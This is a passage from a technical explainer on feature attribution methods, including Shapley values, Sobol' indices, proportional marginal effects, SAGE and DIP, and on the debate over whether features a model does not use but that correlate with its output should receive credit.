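In the example, the function's slope in x₃ is signal₁ − signal₂, so gradient-based explanations credit the distractor at almost every input. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME and two other methods gave the distractor substantial credit, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

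Gjølbye and colleagues also derive a credit of exactly zero, but they use the covariances of the whole data set, which change when the method concentrates on nearby points. Within a small round neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated, so the pattern is almost the same as the original weights. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood small enough for a linear approximation to work but large enough for the features to remain correlated.

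The main tests used 40,000 artificial images of 64 × 64 pixels, each containing one or two Tetris-shaped blocks against random noise. The shapes determined the class, so the researchers knew which pixels an explanation should highlight. In half of the scenarios they smoothed the noise, which made neighbouring pixels correlated and turned some background pixels into suppressors. They trained neural networks to at least 90% accuracy and compared PatternLocal with established explanation methods and with two edge detectors, which ignore the network.

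PatternLocal did clearly better than all the others when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It also did so when the shapes were moved and rotated at random and the noise was not smoothed. When the noise was smoothed for these moved and rotated shapes, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods but was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. The sharp outlines of the shapes suit an edge detector. In brain scans with artificial lesions, which have softer outlines, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's highlighted regions matched the lesions better than LIME's.

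The comparison was fair in that the researchers tuned every method's settings, but they did so using the known correct answers. Users with real data don't have those answers, so they may not find settings that work as well. The method also needs enough training data near each input, and the images must be aligned so that a given pixel represents roughly the same thing in each one. This is often true of medical scans but usually not of ordinary photographs.

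### Use and association

For a linear model with Gaussian features, how the different effects credit a feature depends mostly on whether its coefficient is zero and whether it is associated with the model's output. The table leaves out single inputs at which an effect happens to be zero, and particular correlations at which the terms of a Shapley value happen to cancel.

| | Associated with the output | Not associated with the output |
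|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient not zero** | Ordinary used feature. Credit from every effect under every removal rule. | Suppressor. Credit from all baseline and marginal effects, and from the conditional partial and full effects. None from the conditional pure effect. |
| **Coefficient zero** | Unused but correlated feature, such as x₄. Credit from the conditional pure and partial effects only. | Usually no credit from any effect. The conditional partial effect can be an exception. |

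The exception arises when an unused feature's correlations with the used features cancel. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, and an unused x₃ has correlation 0.5 with x₁ and −0.5 with x₂. All three have mean 0 and variance 1. x₃ alone does not help predict the sum, but it helps predict x₂ once x₁ is known, and x₁ once x₂ is known. At (1, 1, 1), adding x₃ changes the expected output by −1/3 when only x₁ is known and by 1 when only x₂ is known, which gives x₃ a Shapley value of about 0.11.

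## The same effects over a whole data set: shares of variance and of prediction error

The credits so far explain one input at a time, and they change from input to input. To describe a model over a whole data set, we can replace the restricted prediction at one input with its variance across all inputs:

v(S) = Var(F_S(X)).

v is 0 when no features are known, because the restricted prediction is then the same for every input, and it equals the variance of the output when all features are known. Fumagalli and colleagues call v the global sensitivity game. The pure, partial and full effects are defined as before, with v(S) in place of F_S(x).

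Engineers have long used these quantities in sensitivity analysis, which aims to find the uncertain inputs that account for most of the uncertainty in a simulation's output. When divided by the output's variance, the pure effect is the first-order Sobol' index, the partial effect is the Shapley effect and the full effect is the total index. Removal is conditional below unless stated otherwise.

### Shares of variance for the four features

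At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ is 4 × (3 + 6 × 0.9) = 33.6. If only x₄ is known, the restricted prediction is 5.4x₄, with variance 5.4² = 29.16. So x₄ alone accounts for 86.8% of the output's variance, even though the function doesn't use it. For x₁, the restricted prediction is 5.6x₁, with variance 31.36, which is 93.3% of the output's variance.

The full effect is the variance that remains when all the other features are known. It is zero for x₄. For x₁, the variance given the other three features is 1 − 3 × 0.81 ÷ 2.8 = 0.132. Multiplying this by the squared coefficient, 2² = 4, gives 0.529, or 1.6% of the total.

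The Shapley effect again averages over the four positions in which x₄ can become known. Learning x₄ first adds 29.16 to the explained variance, learning it second adds 0.682, third 0.061 and last 0. The average is 7.476, or 22.2% of the total variance, which leaves 25.9% for each of the three features the model uses.

| Share of output variance | Feature | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
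| First-order index (pure) | Used | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| First-order index (pure) | Unused | 0% | 37.5% | 86.8% |
| Shapley effect (partial) | Used | 33.3% | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Shapley effect (partial) | Unused | 0% | 10.9% | 22.2% |
| Total index (full) | Used | 33.3% | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Total index (full) | Unused | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern matches the single prediction, though x₄ now gets 86% as much credit as a feature the model uses, instead of 92%. The figure was higher for the single prediction because all four features are equal at (1, 1, 1, 1), whereas in most inputs they differ.

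The first-order and total indices also equal the average squares of the corresponding single-prediction effects, divided by the variance. Averaging squared Shapley values in the same way does not give the Shapley effect. For x₄, the squared Shapley value averages only 2.2 over the data, or 6.5% of the variance, while the Shapley effect is 22.2%.

### Sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs

Sobol' indices are easy to interpret when the inputs are independent. The variances of the functional ANOVA components then add up to the output's variance, and each feature's Shapley effect is at least its first-order index and at most its total index. With correlated inputs, the first-order index can exceed the total index, as it does for all four features when the correlation is 0.9.

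The Shapley effect can even lie outside the range between the first-order and total indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) analyses the model X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are correlated and X₂ is independent of both. If all variances are 1 and the correlation is about 0.71, the paper's formulas give X₃ a first-order index of 25%, a total index of 25% and a Shapley effect of 29%. The Shapley effect is larger because X₃ adds more explained variance, on average, when it enters second than when it enters first or last.

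One earlier response was to use Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA and measure each part's importance by its covariance with the output. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, object that such measures can be negative. For example, the model 2x₁ − x₂ has an output variance of 1.4 when the inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The part −x₂ has a covariance of −0.8 with the output, so x₂ gets −57% and x₁ gets 157%. A feature that the model ignores would get 0%, so it would rank above x₂.

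Shapley effects can't be negative. Knowing one more input never lowers the variance that the best prediction explains, so every change in the average is zero or positive. In the same example, x₂ gets 30%. Owen and Prieur point out that Shapley effects exist for any distribution of the inputs, as long as the output has finite variance.

### Shapley's joke

Owen and Prieur include a two-line example that later caused some trouble. The output is simply X₁, and a second input X₂, which the model doesn't use, has a correlation of ρ with it. Both are standard Gaussian. By itself X₁ explains everything and X₂ explains ρ². Once X₁ is known, X₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley effects are

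X₁: 1 − ρ²/2, X₂: ρ²/2.

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused input gets 40.5% of the variance. Later writers named this result Shapley's joke.

Owen and Prieur present it as a property of the measure. In the extreme case, where two inputs determine each other exactly, the inputs get equal Shapley effects whatever their coefficients. Their example is the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 10⁶x₂. The first input has a far larger coefficient and variance, but they consider equal importance "quite reasonable" because the output is a function of either input alone.

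Whether this result is a problem depends on the purpose. In sensitivity analysis, factor prioritization means finding the inputs whose uncertainty is most worth reducing, and factor fixing means finding inputs that can be set to a constant. Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for factor fixing, because a value near zero shows that an input matters neither through the model nor through its correlations. But an input that the model ignores can still have a large Shapley effect. In this example, the two Sobol' indices resolve the ambiguity. Iooss and Prieur note that a total index of zero with a positive first-order index means that the input matters only through its correlation with others.

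### LMG, PMVD and the exclusion property

Statisticians had faced the same problem in linear regression when dividing R², the share of the target's variation that a regression explains, among correlated predictors. The LMG measure, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, is the Shapley value with R² as the payoff.

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) illustrates LMG with two predictors. Let a be the share of variance that only x₁ explains, c the share that only x₂ explains, and b the share that either could explain. LMG gives a + b/2 to x₁ and c + b/2 to x₂. The squared semi-partial correlation, which measures what a predictor adds when it enters the model last, gives a to x₁ and c to x₂, leaving out b.

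They also equate a + b with the squared standardized regression coefficient, but when predictors are correlated, a + b equals the squared correlation with the target. In Shapley's joke, for example, X₂ has a coefficient of 0 but a squared correlation of ρ². The shared part b can also be negative. In the two-channel suppressor example, the first channel alone explains half of the output's variance, the second alone explains none, and together they explain all of it, so b is −50%. LMG then gives 75% to the first channel and 25% to the suppressor.

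Some statisticians want any predictor with a coefficient of zero to have an importance of zero. LMG does not meet this condition, which is called the exclusion property. Feldman proposed the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) in 2005 to satisfy it. PMVD also averages over orders, but it gives some orders more weight than others.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, carried this idea over from linear regression to models of any form. Their proportional marginal effects (PME) divide the output's variance in three steps:

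1. For every set of inputs, calculate the total index of the set, which is the share of variance that becomes unexplained when that set is unknown and all other inputs are known.
2. For every order in which the inputs could be removed, multiply together the total indices of the growing set of removed inputs. The weight of the order is 1 divided by this product, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.
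3. For every order, give each input the increase in unexplained variance at the moment of its removal. Average these increases using the weights.

With equal weights, the third step would give the Shapley effects, because the Shapley value is the same whether we add or remove inputs one at a time.

In the model 2x₁ + x₂, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the total indices are 8.8% for x₁, 2.2% for x₂ and 100% for both together. If we remove x₁ first, it gets 8.8% and x₂ gets the remaining 91.2%. If we remove x₂ first, it gets 2.2% and x₁ gets 97.8%. The weights of the two orders are proportional to 1/8.8 and 1/2.2, a ratio of 1 to 4, so the second order has a weight of 0.8. The weighted averages are 80% for x₁ and 20% for x₂, whereas the Shapley effects are 53% and 47%.

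An unused input gets zero because the weights favour orders that remove the least necessary inputs first. As an input's total index approaches zero, all the weight shifts to orders that remove it first, and the explained variance lost by removing it in those orders also approaches zero. An unused input has a total index of exactly zero, which would make the weights require division by zero, so Herin and colleagues extend the definition. They prove that all unused inputs then get zero and all others get a positive share, provided that no input is an exact function of the rest. In the four-feature model, x₄ gets nothing and each used feature gets a third of the variance at any correlation below 1.

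The unused input gets zero only when we apply proportional weights to total indices. If we applied the same weights to the variance that each set of inputs explains alone, the unused input in Shapley's joke would get ρ² ÷ (1 + ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9 that is 45%, more than its Shapley effect.

PME also behave differently from Shapley effects when the model uses every input. In one of their analytical cases, Herin and colleagues study X₁ + βX₂ + X₃, where only X₂ and X₃ are correlated. For β = 10 and a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give:

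| Input | Coefficient | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| X₂ | 10 | 57.4% | 98.2% |
| X₃ | 1 | 41.7% | 1.0% |

Herin and colleagues see the clearer ranking as an advantage, but it is a drawback when inputs are nearly copies of each other. As the correlation in the earlier example approaches 1, the models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ give almost the same output for every input that occurs. PME still split the variance 80 to 20 for one model and 20 to 80 for the other, while the Shapley effects approach an equal split for both. Owen and Prieur's argument for treating interchangeable inputs equally therefore counts against PME.

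PME also don't satisfy one of Shapley's four conditions, that the credits for a sum of two payoffs are the sums of the separate credits. And x₄ has a PME of zero, as a column of random numbers would, although x₄ alone explains 86.8% of the variance. Herin and colleagues suggest reporting Shapley effects alongside PME, because an input with a positive Shapley effect and a PME of zero matters only through correlation. The first-order and total indices already identify such inputs, but unlike PME they don't divide the variance into shares that add up to 100%.

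### Radiation doses from CT scans

Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, compared the two measures on the doses that organs absorb during childhood CT scans. Epidemiologists who study whether these scans raise the risk of cancer calculate the doses with a program called NCICT, because nobody can measure them directly. Foucault and colleagues wanted to know which of eight inputs contributed most to the variation in the calculated doses. The inputs included the patient's age and gender, where the scan started and ended, and the machine's settings.

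A study of 8,848 examinations from French hospitals had no formula for the distribution of the inputs, so it estimated the conditional variances by comparing each examination with its nearest neighbours in the data. The start and end of the scanned region had a correlation of 0.79.

For head scans, the measures gave largely similar results for the dose to the brain. The tube current-time product, which controls the quantity of X-rays, had a Shapley effect of 27.6% and a PME of 27.0%. For tube voltage, the values were 23.9% and 23.7%. The end of the scanned region had a Shapley effect of 21.2% but a PME of only 15.4%, which the researchers attributed to its correlations with other inputs.

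They differed more on the dose to the bone marrow in scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Voltage's share rose from 41.0% to 53.9%, while that of the current-time product fell from 13.8%, in third place, to 2.6%, in last place. Yet the dose is directly proportional to the current-time product in the program's formula, so a low PME does not prove that an input is unimportant to the calculation. The estimates are also rough because this group contained only 823 examinations.

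Some estimates could not be correct. For example, gender had a negative Shapley effect (−0.2%) for the brain dose in head scans, which Foucault and colleagues attribute to errors in the nearest-neighbour method. They call it reassuring that every PME was positive, because the program does use all eight inputs. This is a weak check, because PME exclude an unused input only if its estimated total index is exactly zero, and estimation error makes that rare.

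### Prediction error

Shares of variance show which features change the model's output, whether or not that output is accurate. Many popular importance measures are instead based on how much worse the model predicts the target when a feature is missing. In what Fumagalli and colleagues call the global risk game, the value of a set S of features is the reduction in average error from knowing S. The pure, partial and full effects apply to this game as before.

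Permutation importance and conditional feature importance are both full effects, the first under marginal removal and the second under conditional removal. SAGE, which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the partial effect. Its definition uses conditional removal, but in practice people compute it with marginal removal, according to Fumagalli and colleagues.

These choices lead to very different numbers for the four-feature model at a correlation of 0.9. With squared error, and ignoring the tiny random error in the target, the reductions are:

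| Measure | Used feature | Unused feature |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4 | 0 |
| Conditional feature importance | 0.53 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 8.71 | 7.48 |
| SAGE, marginal | 11.2 | 0 |

The first two rows follow the definitions of Fumagalli and colleagues, who average the predictions over replacement values before calculating the error. Shuffling a column and scoring each data row separately doubles both numbers for a feature the model uses, because the replacement value adds its own variation.

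The conditional rows equal the full and partial effects on variance. If a model outputs the average of the target given the features, the reduction in squared error from knowing S under conditional removal is exactly Var(F_S(X)). So whether a SAGE score can credit an unused feature depends on which version the software computes.

Under marginal removal, the order in which features become known matters even though the model is additive. Of the features the model uses, the first to become known reduces the error by 18.4, the second by 11.2 and the third by 4. So correlation alone can produce a gap between the pure and full effects for prediction error, though not for a single prediction.

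### Negative importance in California

Fumagalli and colleagues applied these measures to a neural network that predicts house prices in California. Latitude and longitude had negative pure importance under marginal removal, which means that giving the model either one alone made its predictions worse than giving it no features. The researchers call this counter-intuitive and attribute it to marginal removal.

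The model 2x₁ − x₂ at a correlation of 0.9 shows how a feature's pure importance can be negative. If we know neither input, we predict 0 and the average squared error is 1.4. If we know only x₂, marginal removal sets x₁ to its average, so we predict −x₂. But a high x₂ usually comes with a high x₁. At x₂ = 1 the actual output averages 0.8, while the prediction is −1. The average squared error over the whole data set rises to 4, so the pure importance of x₂ is 1.4 − 4 = −2.6. Conditional removal would instead predict 0.8x₂, which reduces the error from 1.4 by 0.64.

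California runs from north-west to south-east, so northern places also tend to lie further west. Marginal removal combines northern latitudes with eastern longitudes anyway, so many of the hypothetical houses fall outside the state, where the network has no training data.

The pair also had a strong positive joint part, which Fumagalli and colleagues take as evidence that the exact location matters for the network's predictions. For another model of the same data, they measured variance instead of error and found a negative joint part, which they interpret as redundancy. The signs alone don't establish either interpretation, because a model with no interaction can produce both. For 2x₁ − x₂, the joint part under marginal removal is +3.6 for error and −3.6 for variance.

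### Separating interaction from dependence

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that conditional removal has a similar ambiguity. In one example, the target is X₁ + X₂ and the features are independent. In another, the target is X₁ + X₂ + √6 X₁X₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains 50% of the variance and the two together explain 100%. The effects of the interaction and the correlation cancel exactly in the second example, so no measure based on these shares can distinguish the two cases.

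Their decomposition, DIP, separates the two. It starts from the full effect of a feature on explained variance, which people often estimate by refitting the model without that feature. DIP splits this score into three parts:

full effect = standalone contribution + interaction surplus − dependence term.

The standalone contribution is the pure effect. For the other two parts, we find the best predictor that is the sum of a function of the feature and a function of all the other features together. The part of the best unrestricted predictor that this sum can't reproduce is pure interaction, and its variance is the interaction surplus.

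The dependence term comes from the two functions in the sum, g₁ for the feature and g₂ for the rest. It equals the variance of g₁ that the other features can predict, plus the variance of g₂ that the feature can predict, plus twice the covariance of g₁ and g₂. The first two quantities measure redundancy and can't be negative. The covariance can be, and if it is negative enough to make the whole term negative, dependence makes the features more useful together than apart.

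König and colleagues illustrate this with exam scores. Homework adds four points and a review session adds two. Half of the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of all students do both or neither. The average score is the same with and without the session, because those who attend mostly skipped the homework. Homework alone explains a variance of 2.25, the session alone explains 0, and together they explain 3. The extra 0.75 comes entirely from the dependence between homework and the session, so the session is a suppressor.

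For the four-feature model at a correlation of 0.9, DIP gives:

| Share of variance | Standalone | Interaction | Dependence | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used feature | 93.3% | 0% | −91.8% | 1.6% |
| Unused feature | 86.8% | 0% | −86.8% | 0% |

The interaction column correctly shows that the model has no product terms, while the joint parts under conditional removal don't show this. But the used and unused features look similar, and only the exact zero in the last column distinguishes x₄.

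König and colleagues also applied DIP to 6,496 wines, with a quality score as the target. Citric acidity was among the best predictors by itself, but its full effect was near zero because other measurements contained the same information. Residual sugar had one of the highest full effects but predicted little alone. Sugar raises a wine's density, and the two have opposite associations with quality, so their effects cancel unless both are known.

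In the California data, the full effects of latitude and longitude came mostly from interactions, even after DIP had separated out the dependence. This supports the view that exact location matters, at least for the best predictor of these prices. Ocean proximity, by contrast, was useful alone, but its full effect was small because latitude and longitude already show how close a house is to the sea.

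## Is credit for an unused feature an error?

Depending on the method, the unused feature x₄ gets either no credit or almost as much as a feature the model uses. We can't determine by calculation which number should be called the feature's importance, and researchers have defended at least five answers.

### Credit for what the model computes

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a model's inputs from the true features of the person or object being described. The true features normally determine the inputs, but we can set the inputs to any values we like, and the output depends only on those values. Removing features should therefore mean intervening on the inputs, which is what marginal removal does. We don't need to know how the features cause one another in the world, because only the inputs' causal effect on the output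 matters.

In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model returns x₁ and ignores a second feature that always equals x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), conditional removal splits the credit of 0.5 equally between the two features, while marginal removal gives all of it to x₁. Janzing and colleagues consider the equal split a mistake, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average, as Aas and colleagues had tried to do. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal average, which Lundberg and Lee used as a convenient approximation, was the right quantity.

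Sundararajan and Najmi agree, and require that a feature the model never uses get zero credit. Their reason is practical. If a lender's model leaves out an attribute that a fairness rule forbids, conditional credit for that attribute could still lead an auditor to believe that the model breaks the rule.

The experiments meant to show that such credit is an error are weaker than the arguments. Janzing and colleagues repeatedly fitted linear models to smartphone motion data and found that marginal Shapley values came closer to the correct credits than conditional ones. But they defined the correct credit as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model that used three of ten features to data on 442 diabetes patients, and conditional Shapley values credited the other seven too. But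 they estimated the conditional averages from patients with exactly matching values, and a patient whose every measurement is unique matches nobody else. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives all ten equal shares. Even a column of random numbers among the ten would get a tenth, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

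A defender of conditional removal can reply that the slots matter less than this position assumes. A model that returns x₁ and one that returns x₂ agree on every input that can occur here, yet marginal removal gives them opposite explanations, as it did for 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and 6x₄ when the four features were exact copies. If the model is flexible, the credits from marginal removal may also reflect unreliable extrapolation.

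### Why Shapley's conditions do not settle it

Shapley's rule gives no credit to a null player, which is a player that never changes any coalition's payoff. This condition applies to the game, whose payoff is the restricted prediction, and not to the model's formula. Under conditional removal, learning x₄ changes that payoff, so x₄ is not a null player and can receive credit without violating the condition. Under marginal removal, x₄ is a null player and gets no credit. The condition holds in both games, so we can't use it to choose between them.

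*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) describes the condition as a guarantee of zero credit for a feature "completely disconnected from the model's output". This wording is too loose to settle the case of x₄. The formula does not use x₄, but x₄ has a correlation of 0.93 with the output, and the dispute is about whether such a feature counts as disconnected.

Sundararajan and Najmi avoid the ambiguity by stating the conditions for the model's formula instead of the game. They also add two conditions: changing a feature's units shouldn't change its credit, and if the output never falls when a feature rises, the feature's credit shouldn't fall either. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, Shapley values with baseline removal are the only method that meets all the conditions. This rules out conditional removal only for someone who already accepts that credit should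 be based on the formula.

Sundararajan and Najmi's conditions are also stricter than some of their allies want. Take the model x₁ + x₂ with independent features that are each 1 or 2, where x₁ is 2 in 50% of cases and x₂ is 2 in 90%. At (2, 2), marginal removal gives x₁ a credit of 0.5 and x₂ a credit of 0.1. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the formula treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

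One alleged failure of conditional Shapley values comes from comparing games with different players. Sundararajan and Najmi report that the credits for the sum of two models, y² and x, don't equal the sums of the credits for each model. At their example input, y gets 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second, but 13.25 from the sum. They explain each separate model with only the feature it uses, and the sum with both. If both features take part every time, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which adds up to the 13.25 it gets from the sum.

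*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives another version of the null-player condition, which requires zero credit only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on the feature. The density in the four-feature example depends on x₄, so this version permits credit for it. We therefore can't use the axioms to decide whether that credit is an error until we know whether they apply to the formula, to the game, or to the formula and the data together.

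### Credit for the information a feature carries

Defenders of conditional removal want explanations to stay on the data manifold, the region where real inputs lie. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) cites *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye and colleagues, 2020) for the objection that marginal removal evaluates models on impossible combinations of values. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) makes conditional removal the default for its fast estimator, partly because the resulting credits reflect the "information communicated by each feature" rather than the model's "algebraic" dependence on it.

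In the four-feature example, x₄ helps predict the output even though the formula doesn't use it. If we know only x₄, conditional removal predicts 5.4x₄, with an average squared error of 4.44 over the data set. Ignoring x₄ means always predicting 0, which raises the average squared error to 33.6. Beechey and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that learn by trial and error. Among all rules that use only some of an agent's observations, the conditional average predicts the agent's behavior with the smallest squared error.

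But this information is about the output and tells us little about how the model produces it. We could work out the 5.4 from a table of inputs and outputs without seeing the formula. The definition also doesn't limit which columns we can add to that table, so we could include ones the model never received, such as the applicant's shoe size, and any that correlate with the output could get credit.

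### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither removal rule is right in general. They recommend marginal removal for questions about a particular model and conditional removal for questions about the process that generated the data, and they illustrate each case with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time in that order. After each step they recorded the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which logistic regression is linear. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the numbers in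 the text.

The marginal ranking was almost certain to win, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean lowers the output by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. Still, the experiment shows that applicants who follow the conditional ranking do much worse in practice, because they change features that the model barely uses or doesn't use at all.

The second experiment used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes twice, by the average size of their conditional Shapley values and of their marginal ones. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the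 marginal ranking, and both included more than expected by chance.

A two-gene example suggests why. Suppose gene 1 drives the response, but the lasso keeps only gene 2, which has a correlation of 0.9 with gene 1. When both genes have the value 1 and the model returns the value of gene 2, marginal removal gives gene 1 no credit. Conditional removal credits gene 1 with 0.45 and gene 2 with 0.55, so the true cause is still credited. But if the lasso correctly keeps gene 1 instead, conditional removal gives the 0.45 to gene 2, which does not drive the response. In this experiment, the benefit of recovering true causes evidently outweighed the harm of crediting irrelevant genes, but this need not happen in other data.

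The researchers also fitted an elastic net, whose penalty tends to spread coefficients over correlated features, and used marginal Shapley values to explain it. This recovered about as many of the true genes as the lasso with conditional removal. Fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Their mortality model, described earlier, does not use body mass index. It predicts reasonably well. Given one person who died within five years and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 77% of the time. Its marginal Shapley values for body mass index are zero, but the later review by Chen, Covert and colleagues reports that the conditional values "still give high importance" to it. Someone choosing by purpose would accept both results, the zero as a description of the model and the high value as a description of the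 data.

That division is too coarse for scientific discovery. Both kinds of Shapley value can credit a suppressor, so a gene with no relation to the drug response could rank high under either. "True to the data" also covers both the pure and the full conditional effect, which can be very different for a strongly correlated feature. A purpose helps us choose only if it is specific enough to determine which quantity we need.

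### Association with the target

Haufe and colleagues set a different test in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, where a feature gets credit only if it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that the usual purposes of explanations presuppose this association. For example, a doctor may reject a diagnosis if the explanation highlights something unrelated to the disease, and a scientist may take a highlighted variable as a lead.

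This test reverses both verdicts we get from the formula. Credit for x₄ passes because x₄ is strongly correlated with the target, while credit for a suppressor fails even though the model depends on it. Haufe and colleagues call the requirement necessary but not sufficient, so they are not committed to saying x₄ deserves credit.

The requirement can exclude informative features because it considers each feature alone, and some are informative only in combination. In the earlier example of two signals whose signs had to match, neither signal alone was associated with the label, but together they determined it. Haufe and colleagues mention the discovery of diseases that depend on interactions between genes, and a gene of this kind could fail their test. Credit for a suppressor can also be useful. If the sensor that records only the heartbeat breaks, the brain-recording model x₁ − x₂ stops working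 properly, and someone relying on an explanation that leaves out x₂ would have no warning of this.

### Causal graphs

The remaining position is that correlation alone shouldn't determine how credit passes between features. If one feature causes another, credit should pass in that direction only. This requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

There are two main ways to use the graph. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed, keep conditional removal but count only the orders in which causes become known before their effects. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, count every order, but instead of conditioning on a feature's value, we imagine intervening in the real world to set the feature to that value. This changes the feature's effects but not its causes.

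The model 2x₁, with an unused x₂ and a correlation of 0.9, shows the difference. At (1, 1), the credits are:

| Source of the correlation | Asymmetric: x₁ | Asymmetric: x₂ | Causal: x₁ | Causal: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A hidden cause of both | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |

When x₂ causes x₁, both methods credit x₂ even though the model doesn't use it. There is a good case for this, because changing x₂ in the world would change x₁ and therefore the model's output. When a hidden cause produces the correlation instead, changing x₂ would not affect the output, and only the causal version gives x₂ zero credit.

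Rozenfeld uses the asymmetric credits to argue against conditional removal. Averaging the first two rows gives the ordinary conditional Shapley values, 1.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal mixes two incompatible causal stories, treats correlation as causation and is "fundamentally flawed". When no graph is available, Rozenfeld recommends marginal removal, which ignores causal links between features instead of assuming them.

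The equality holds, but it shows little about causation because it follows from the definition of the Shapley value. Two features can be added in only two orders, each causal story selects one of them, and the Shapley value averages the credits from both. Conditional removal makes a causal claim only if we read its credits causally. Someone who reads 0.9 as a measure of information hasn't claimed that x₂ causes anything.

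Causal methods are hard to apply in practice because we rarely know the causal graph. Chen, Covert and colleagues write that it is unknown in the vast majority of applications, and they recommend marginal and conditional Shapley values for that reason.

### Editing an input

Haufe and colleagues point out that a regulator, a physician and a developer ask different questions of the same model, and that no single explanation answers them all. Three common tasks bear this out. For the four-feature model at a correlation of 0.9, they give these answers:

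| Question | x₁ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the output fall if we edit the value from 1 to 0? | 2 | 0 |
| How much of the output's variance does the feature predict alone? | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| How much do we lose if we estimate the feature from the others? | 1.6% | 0% |

An applicant who asks what the model would output with one entry changed needs the full effect under baseline removal, with the new value as the baseline. We can compute it by running the model once with each value. This question is about the model's formula, so Janzing and colleagues are right here about which inputs matter.

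The conditional effects can overstate or understate how much the output changes when a feature changes. For x₁, the pure effect of 5.6 is far too large and the full effect of 0.07 is far too small. For x₄, the pure effect is 5.4, although changing x₄ doesn't change the output. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which even the direction is wrong. The model is 100x + y, and the data contain the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. With x at 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional Shapley value of y falls from 16.1 to −7.9. It falls because x is always 1 in these data when y is 0, but only half the time when y is 1.

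Marginal Shapley values answer the question for linear models if the new value is the mean, but not in general. In the earlier model with products, x₁ has a Shapley value of about −0.17 at (1, −1, 2), but resetting x₁ to 0 raises the output by 2. For loan decisions, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so all the credit goes to features the applicant can change.

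Editing an entry on a form differs from changing the fact it records. Suppose that x₄ causes the other three features and shares no hidden cause with them. Lowering the actual value of x₄ from 1 to 0 then lowers each of the others by 0.9 on average, and the output by 5.4. If the other three cause x₄ instead, lowering x₄ leaves the output unchanged. The correlations can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires causal knowledge. Haufe and colleagues also warn that a change that improves the model's output may not improve the outcome it predicts, such as whether the borrower repays.

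### Finding a proxy for a protected attribute

A lender may leave gender or ethnicity out of a model and still want to know whether other inputs act as proxies for it. The marginal and baseline effects of the omitted attribute are zero however the model uses the other inputs, so the lender can't use those effects to rule out proxies.

The pure conditional effect does answer this question if we add the attribute to the explanation as an unused feature. Its pure effect for a member of a group is the group's average output minus the overall average. If two equally large groups have average credit scores of 52 and 46, their pure effects are 3 and −3. For a linear model, we can also see where the association comes from. The 5.4 for x₄ is the sum of 1.8 through each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, so all three are equally strong proxies.

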